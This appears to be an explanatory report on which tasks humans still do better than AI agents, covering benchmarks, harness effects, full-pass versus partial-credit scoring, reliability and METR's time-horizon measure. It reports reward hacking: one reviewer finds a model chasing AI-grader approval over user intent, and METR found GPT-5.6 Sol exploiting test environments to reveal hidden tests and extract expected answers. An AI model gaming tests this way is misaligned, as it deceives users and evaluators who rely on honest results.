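# What humans can still do that AI agents cannot, and how long the gaps may last

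## AI agents, benchmarks and the humans they are compared with

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a robot. Agents now write software, do research and handle office work, and on a growing number of tests the best of them outscore human specialists. A gap remains wherever a competent person can finish a task to an accepted standard and no agent can do so reliably without help. Some of these tasks are quite ordinary. Identifying gaps takes care because an agent's score depends a good deal on the software around the model and the marking method, and what the score means depends on which humans took the same test.

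### One office task, step by step

The Russian technology outlet CNews defines an agent as an autonomous program that makes its own decisions, plans and carries out complex tasks with minimal human involvement (*ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании*, 2026).

Suppose a manager types, "Find out which of October's supplier invoices we haven't paid, and email the list to Priya." The model receives this request as text, along with standing instructions and a description of the tools it can use, such as tools for searching the shared drive, reading a spreadsheet, running a short program and sending email. A language model by itself only produces text, so its first output is a search command in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result, 38 file names, to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text, including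 the result, and produces its next line.

The model next requests the payments spreadsheet. It then writes a short piece of code to match invoice numbers against payments, which finds five invoices without a match. One of the five suppliers appears in the spreadsheet under a misspelt name, with the right amount beside it. If the agent checks for this, it will cut the list to four; otherwise it will send Priya a wrong list in a confident email. Either way, the loop continues until the model produces a closing message with no tool request.

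The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It supplies the agent's tools, instructions and any memory. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the limit is a million tokens (word fragments), according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A long enough job will still exceed that limit, and the harness then has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary.

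A 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, suggests how much the test setup can affect an agent's score. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI then switched on two settings in its own programming interface, one that keeps the reasoning from move to move and one that summarises old text, which the official harness cut off. With these settings, the company reported a score of 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the second test itself, and not necessarily on the same puzzles, so the increase is only a rough guide to the settings' effect.

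François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair as long as testers report them along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The same rule seems sensible for comparisons with people. A person working on a puzzle remembers why they made their last move, and a harness that erases an agent's memory of its reasons tests a worse agent than the one customers can buy.

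### Benchmarks, saturation and rubrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the usual design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that expert humans can complete in several hours. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete. The prime example of it is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that remained useful for comparing systems for a remarkably long time. GPQA is now saturated, meaning that the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems.

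Models can approach a benchmark's ceiling quickly. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of many threads in a very long text, earlier models scored below 40% before Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%. A few benchmarks have no natural ceiling. One is PostTrainBench, which measures how effectively an AI system can give another model further training. Epoch AI sees no reason to stop tracking scores on it once a system matches human performance.

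Saturating a benchmark is good evidence that AI agents can do the tasks in the test, but weaker evidence that they can do the job those tasks came from. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark quickly, and most jobs include many that it can't. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the leading models already manage most of the basic tasks in the testing firm's robotics preview, so the firm is adding harder ones. Success on the basic tasks doesn't show that robots can run a household.

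When work has no single right answer, graders use a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rubric for a two-page market summary might include points for giving the size of the market, dating the figures, naming the main competitors and following the company's template. An expert or another language model scores the work against the list, but a client may well refuse a summary that earns nine out of ten. Somebody must write down in advance what good work looks like, and people tend to leave out the things everyone takes for granted.

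An agent can also score well without doing what the user wanted. In his newsletter review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason to trust a rubric score more when people who work in the field have looked at the finished work.

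### Which humans?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the agent. Testers can get one directly by recruiting people, giving them the same instructions and materials as the agent, and recording how many tasks they finish and how long they take. This becomes expensive when the tasks take days and require specialists such as tax lawyers, so testers look for cheaper methods.

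Benchmark makers sometimes settle for a rough trial of human performance. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave several AI systems the manual and asked at which step each part is first used. Top models scored around 40%. Epoch AI does not claim a strong human baseline, but its light experiments suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

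Another way to compare agents with humans is to use a setting where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Similarly, the Remote Labor Index compares agents' work with what professionals delivered on the same projects.

Contest programming offers the best of these borrowed baselines and the clearest recent case of humans losing a lead. AtCoder, which runs programming contests in Japan, invites the previous year's top 12 performers in each of two divisions to its World Tour Finals. The heuristic division sets an open-ended problem on which contestants try to maximise their score. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won it, scoring about 9.5% higher than an OpenAI model, by the figures in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against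 AI in coding competitions?* (2025). In July 2026 an OpenAI system won both divisions, even though the organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. In the algorithm division, which asks for exact solutions, the system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The maximum was 8,300, by the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. The system had no internet access and only a small harness. Models also score close to the maximum on GPQA and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

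How much such a win means depends on who the humans were and what they had to work with. *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, a report by Ahn Hye-min for the Korean broadcaster SBS, puts the system's score in the heuristic division at about seven times that of the best human, which does not mean it had seven times the skill. The humans had two days, and Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more to match the result, though he stressed that this is hard to predict. If he is right, the system was much faster than the best programmers in the world, but it is less clear that it did anything they could never do.

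A single win is also weak evidence of reliability. In December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, beat 804 people to win a four-hour AtCoder contest, using about $1,300 worth of calls to other companies' models. But CNews reports that the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and that its rating would rank it only 66th among AtCoder's active users.

The same score can count as a success or a failure depending on which people the AI is compared with. In 2024 OpenAI's system scored in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics, just short of a bronze medal. A year later it reached the 98th. The contestants are the strongest school-age programmers their countries can find. Most adults cannot program at all, so the 2024 system would already have been far ahead of the average person.

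The average person is a reasonable baseline for common sense. SimpleBench, a test of questions that trip up careless readers, uses this baseline, and models' scores rose close to it in the year and a half to May 2026. The same baseline is nearly useless for tax law, because the average person knows very little about it. Experts set a higher bar, but a test may give them only an hour and none of their usual materials, while a professional at work has last year's files, a colleague to ask and several days to finish. The most relevant comparison for what people can still do and agents cannot is with a competent practitioner who has the usual time and tools, because that person might lose to an agent in a one-hour exam but still be the one who gets the accounts filed.

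### The leading models of late 2026

Three American companies make the strongest models, and all three released new ones within ten days in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and Google added Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Carbon the company's most powerful model.

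Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. On 17 November, before Neon was released, the firm ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second, ahead of Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's somewhat older Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Fable 5.2 holds its narrow lead only at its maximum effort setting, where it uses the most computation on each task. Mowshowitz points out that the top models tie at 62 at the next setting down.

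The models' ranking changes on individual tests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. In Anthropic's own table, Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. The vendors reported these figures themselves and chose which tests to show.

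The newest model isn't better at everything either. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, run in OpenAI's Codex harness, Astra only matched its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, and Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz calls Astra the latest frontier model but still uses Opus 5.5 for most things. Any claim that AI can or cannot do a task needs to specify the date, model and harness, and preferably the price.

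### Six things that make a task hard for agents

Most of the saturated tests give the solver all the information it needs, and a program can mark the answers. Ordinary work differs from these tests in at least six ways. The remaining gaps are easiest to examine one difference at a time, though a real job usually involves several.

- The task is long. Closing a small firm's books for the year can take a bookkeeper two weeks, and a wrong figure entered on the first Monday is still in there at the end.
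- It has many scattered parts. The caterer's deadline, the hall's closing time and a cousin's nut allergy all bear on a wedding, and each is in a different email. Getting most of them right is not enough.
- Nobody has written down the standard. "Tidy this up before the board sees it" is a clear instruction to a colleague of five years and a vague one to anybody else. Mowshowitz finds Astra weak at exactly this: it solves extremely hard problems and then has great trouble with what the user wanted.
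- The worker has to learn on the way. A new waiter is slow in the first week, and by the third knows which regulars want the bill early. Epoch AI proposes testing for this with long runs of card games, since people get good at a game by playing it again and again. It reads the existing evidence on whether AI can do the same as negative, but surprisingly patchy.
- The job means weeks of dealing with other people. Whoever organises a school fair has to chase a supplier who doesn't answer, replace the volunteer who drops out and notice when a stallholder is trying it on.
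- Somebody has to handle physical things. The models in the furniture test only had to read the manual. Building the furniture means holding a panel level with one knee and feeling, through the screwdriver, that the screw has gone in crooked.

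## What it takes to count as able to do a task

"The agent can do it" can mean at least five things: that it has done the task once, that it does the task every time, that people accept its work without repairs, that it costs less than a person, or that it has permission to do the job. A demonstration usually shows only that the agent has done the task once, but handing over a job requires most of the others too.

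Suppose a man moving abroad needs his birth certificate in English. An agent may well translate it correctly every time, for a few cents, but if the immigration office wants a signed statement from a human translator, he still can't use the translation. An agent is allowed to compile Priya's list of unpaid invoices, and each attempt costs very little, but an agent that notices the misspelt supplier on Monday may miss it on Tuesday, so somebody has to check every list.

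### Partial credit and full passes

A rubric score can measure partial credit, which is the average share of the criteria that the work meets, whether or not the work is usable. It can also measure the share of full passes, meaning results that meet every criterion or that a client would accept as delivered. These two numbers can be very far apart. If a report has 20 criteria and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one independently, the agent averages 90% partial credit, but only 12% of its reports (0.9 to the power of 20) pass in full.

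Artificial Analysis built its AA-Briefcase benchmark to test office work of this kind. It has 91 tasks across four simulated projects, each several weeks long. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months writing the tasks. An agent may have to produce a financial model or a board presentation from hundreds of files. The benchmark has nearly 2,000 files in total, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other.

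Each task has a list of pass-or-fail checks. In Artificial Analysis' public example project, *AA Briefcase Lite*, one check is whether a market overview splits New Zealand's egg market into four sales channels and gives a figure for each. To pass it, the agent has to use an interview transcript and the team's Slack messages. Graders also compare the quality of the agent's analysis and presentation with another model's.

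At the launch on 18 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50% even with partial credit. Weaker models tended to miss relevant files or hand in something unusable, while stronger ones more often did most of the job but overlooked a requirement. The scattered files explain only part of this, because the stronger models passed only about 55% of the checks that needed nothing beyond the instructions, compared with about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

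The 3% is a harsh measure because missing one criterion fails the whole task. The launch article gives no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of the 91 tasks a good consultant would pass in full. But the test is easier than the real job in one respect, because agents attempt each task separately and a mistake in week one never carries over into the week-four forecast.

The latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* in early December 2026, put Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (1,796) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1,781), all at maximum effort. These are Elo ratings, which score models relative to one another. They show that models have improved (Claude Fable 5.1, from September, has 1,669), but not what share of tasks the new leaders pass in full. That share is probably above 3% by now, but how far above is unknown.

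A more recent full-pass figure comes from legal work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. This version has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, and a task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented fact that matters. With November's models included, Artificial Analysis ranks Astra for Law 6.2 first at 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra second at 15.0%. The best score at the benchmark's launch was 14.2%, but the scoring has since changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis noted that most models at launch already met a majority of the individual criteria. A lawyer would still have had to finish the documents that met only some of them.

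### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

In software, the natural standard for a full pass is whether a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project's code, merges a proposed change or sends it back. Most coding benchmarks use automated tests instead. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared the two standards.

In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers gave a very rough estimate that a person would need an average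 of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

The second study is larger and used outside reviewers. METR (2026) paid four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 submissions by agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The submissions came from five models and addressed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 programming issues with tests attached. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the submissions that passed the tests.

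Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that had been added to the projects months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent whose work maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers rejected some of the agents' changes over style, and others because the code broke something else in the project or failed to solve the problem.

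METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining faults. But the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study is best read as a measure of how good a single unattended attempt was with models from September 2025 and earlier.

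FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tests later models against a standard closer to the maintainers' own. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how it combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote. Work scores zero if it fails on any point that would lead a maintainer to reject it. In June 2026 the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6 on the main set of 100 tasks in a revised version, according to LLM Reference's record of Cognition's figures. The main set includes easier tasks, so the difference between the two scores overstates the progress, but agents no longer score near zero on tasks where code has to be fit to merge.

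Tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI warns that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, which can rule out other valid solutions. METR checked a small sample of failed submissions, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for one of them.

### Once, or every time

If an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it completes k runs in a row with probability p^k. At p = 0.8, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8^5, or 33%. To have a 90% chance of five in a row, the agent would need to succeed about 98% of the time. Even the stricter of METR's two usual time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, allows an average of one failure in five runs.

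AA-AnalystAgent, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, measures repeated success directly. It has 80 questions like those a business analyst might get, such as calculating a figure from California's Medicaid spending reports. The agent answers each question five times, starting afresh each time, and the headline score counts only the questions it gets right all five times. When the benchmark launched in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026). In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*.

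These scores are much higher than the formula predicts. At the launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered correctly in 64% of its attempts. If every attempt had been an independent 64% chance, the model would have got about 11% of the questions right all five times and over 99% right at least once. It actually got 41% right all five times and 81% right at least once, which leaves 40% that it got right on only some attempts and 19% that it never got right.

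Part of the explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. An average of 64% can include many questions that the agent almost always gets right and others that it has no chance of getting right. This variation makes the all-five score higher than the average raised to the fifth power, even if the attempts at any one question are independent.

An agent's repeated attempts at a task often won't be independent, because each attempt uses the same model and the same files. If a column heading is ambiguous, the agent may misread it the same way every time. Artificial Analysis sorted 1,567 failed attempts by cause and found that in 57% of them the agent had settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck to it.

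This helps users in one way, because they can find out which kinds of question the agent handles dependably and give it only those. But it makes mistakes harder to catch by running the agent several times and comparing the answers, since five identical answers may share one error. It also makes claims of ability hard to compare. In early December, the model Inkling 2 Mini had the best score for getting a question right at least once, at 91.3%. The best agents can answer nine in ten of these questions or fewer than two in three, depending on what "can" means.

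### When it pays to try the agent first

An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using if attempts are inexpensive and failures are easy to spot. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, estimates the savings when an expert gives a task to a model, reviews the result and does the work personally if the result isn't good enough.

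An agent's attempt at a task costs a, checking it costs r, and having a person do the task costs h. Trying the agent first always costs a + r. If the agent fails, a person then has to do the task, which adds h. If the agent's chance of success is p, the expected cost is a + r + (1 − p)h, which is less than h only if p is above (a + r)/h.

Suppose, with made-up prices, that an agent's attempt costs $30, checking it costs $20, and having a person do the task costs $200. Trying the agent first breaks even at a success rate of 50/200, or 25%. At a success rate of 50%, the expected cost is $150, a quarter less than going straight to the person. At 20%, it is $210, and the manager would do better to go straight to the person.

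The cost of checking matters more as attempts get cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that in November GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. A similar cut would bring the $30 attempt down to $4.50 and the break-even rate to about 12%. Free attempts would only bring the rate down to 10%, because checking would still cost $20. If a proper check costs $100, as it might for a contract or a set of accounts, the break-even rate for the $30 attempt rises to 65%.

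The same limit applies to time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from GDPval's figures that review time alone would cap the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times, even if every draft were perfect. The GDPval paper puts the speed-up at 1.12 to 1.39 times when the time to redo failed work is included. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts.

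The formula treats a failed attempt as worthless, but a flawed draft often saves some work. METR guessed that the 15 submissions it read in 2025 would need 42 minutes of repair on average, a little over half the time of the original tasks. If repair costs the same fraction of the $200, the total comes to about $158, so an agent that never delivered acceptable work would still save money. This is a reason to take partial credit seriously, but the calculation is hypothetical. In METR's trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

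The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Lijo compares two imaginary analysts who each get an AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the errors in and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive until somebody relies on the figures. To account for this, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to sort out later.

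In Lijo's worked example of when a person could safely stop checking an agent's drafts, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing one wastes 600. Checking therefore saves time unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below that, a person would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The inputs are invented and the model of checking is simple, but it seems right that even a few dozen good results are not enough to justify leaving an agent alone with work where mistakes have serious consequences.

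A good reputation can make the problem worse. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs and told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it knew the true error rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test used one model with its costs spelled out in the prompt, so the size of the effect may be quite different for people.

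### Work reserved for people

An agent may fail to do a job only because people won't let it. In many countries only a registered auditor may sign the audit of a company's accounts, and a juror has to be a person. An engineering firm might be allowed to use an agent's calculation for a roof beam but still have an engineer redo it, because the firm is liable if the roof collapses. Some families would rather hear bad news from a doctor, even a tired one, than from a machine that speaks fluently.

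None of this is evidence that agents can't do the work, and a better model may not help. A law, an insurance contract or somebody's mind has to change, and that can be slow. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy after their invention, as rules, habits and procedures caught up.

One way to separate permission from ability is to hide who did the work from the people judging it, as METR did with its maintainers. If auditors who don't know the author would accept an agent's working papers, the agent can do that part of the audit, even if the law reserves the signature for a person. If they would send the papers back, the agent has a gap in ability, whatever the law allows. A legal restriction and a gap in ability can also exist together, since lawmakers sometimes reserve a job for people because they doubt that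 anything else can do it safely. Agents can also be allowed to do work they do poorly. For example, a landlord is usually free to let an agent answer tenants' complaints, even if it does so badly.

The blind test does not work when the person doing the task is part of what the client wants. A widow who asks her husband's oldest friend to speak at the funeral wants him to speak, even if an agent could write a better speech.

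## Long tasks and the time-horizon measure

Of the six things that make a task hard for agents, length is the easiest to measure, and researchers have studied it most. An agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task, just as a bookkeeper has more chances to make a mistake in two weeks than in ten minutes. METR uses one figure per model, the time horizon, to summarize how long a task the model can handle. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that the agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The 16 hours is the person's working time, and the agent might finish the same task in one hour.

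### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 software and research tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four files, takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speed-up from a program that tests trading strategies.

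Skilled people were then timed as they attempted the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they knew the field but not the particular project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which very slow people affect less than they would an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the time themselves for 21 tasks. People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Because failed attempts are excluded, the lengths are somewhat too short if the people who gave up would have been slow.

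Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks the result. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. It then fits a curve to the passes and failures. If t is the time a task takes people, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

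This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so lengthening a task from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon, where the odds of success are four to one, is h divided by 4^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the curve's slope, β, is about 0.84. For a task that takes a person a 40-hour working week, (40/16)^0.84 is about 2.2, so the model's chance of success is 1/3.2, or about 32%, if the curve holds that far. The chance would be higher if the 50% horizon is above 16 hours and the 80% horizon is correct.

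### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

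Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks. The set adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, it is around 40 hours, or two and a half times the lower bound for Mythos Preview, although the change of tasks makes this comparison loose.

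The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on which models and tasks are included. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
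| Models from 2019 to early 2025, original suite (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Models from 2024 only, original suite (Kwa and colleagues) | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| Full series since 2019, as of January 2026 (METR) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR) | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR) | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 10 times |

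The 207-day figure has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The estimates for later periods rest on fewer models, so one unusual result can change them a lot. The 89-day figure also predates a correction that lowered the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones. Applying that correction would lengthen the doubling time somewhat. Estimates can also differ greatly depending on the tasks used. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, possibly because the time estimates for the easier issues were too low.

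Still, every estimate of the doubling time that leaves out the early models is much shorter than the estimates that start in 2019. Progress on these tasks probably sped up around 2024, and a doubling time of three to five months fits most of the recent data.

### Why METR distrusts its longest readings

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. It is running out of tasks that models usually fail. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Completing one more of those five raises a model's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points, so METR calls any value above 16 hours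 on this suite unreliable.

The uncertainty is already large below 16 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates for recent models more than those for earlier ones. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in regularisation, a technique for limiting extreme shapes in a fitted curve. The fix reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

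Cheating makes these problems worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

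METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which puts Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. That interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removes much of the data METR needed, because many were on the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

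The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is right for someone who wants the work done, because a program that passes its tests by looking up the answers is useless to its buyer. But a cheating attempt doesn't show whether Sol could have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do. The 270-hour figure overstates it, because it counts cheating attempts as successes.

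METR also tests models on long work in other ways. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

### A constant chance of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. A task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so perhaps an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then decays in the same way as a radioactive isotope, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

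p = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 16 hours, Mythos Preview would have a 4.2% chance of failing for each hour of human work in the task. On a 40-hour task its chance of success would be 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, compared with 32% on METR's curve. In Ord's model the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which would be 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR's figure is only 3 hours 6 minutes.

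This mismatch means that Mythos Preview fails more often on tasks of a few hours than Ord's model predicts for an agent that does so well on 16-hour ones. A higher 50% horizon would widen the mismatch, because the predicted 80% horizon would rise too. Other AI models show the same pattern. In Ord's model, the 50% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times as long as its 80% horizon (4 hours 49 minutes compared with 27 minutes), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

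In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He had seen an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter, k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, and mostly around 0.6. Because k had changed little over the years, newer models had improved by failing less often at every stage of a task.

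A declining risk of failure could mean that agents get more careful as they work, but it can also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues report that they differ widely for AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 5 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks and 81% of tasks that take 3 hours 6 minutes. These rates almost exactly match Mythos Preview's, even though the agent's risk of failure is constant throughout any one task. The agent would also complete 38% of 40-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half.

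If something like this is true, the 50% horizon is an average over kinds of work in which an agent's success rate varies widely. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may be poor at some two-hour tasks and good at some week-long ones.

People's success rate falls more slowly with task length than agents' does, with a k of about 0.37. If a person and an agent both had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, then on these curves the person would have about a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task and the agent about 6%. Ord considers this gap important, and it may be. But METR's human data come from many people, and a mix of stronger and weaker workers would lower k even if each of them had a constant risk of failure.

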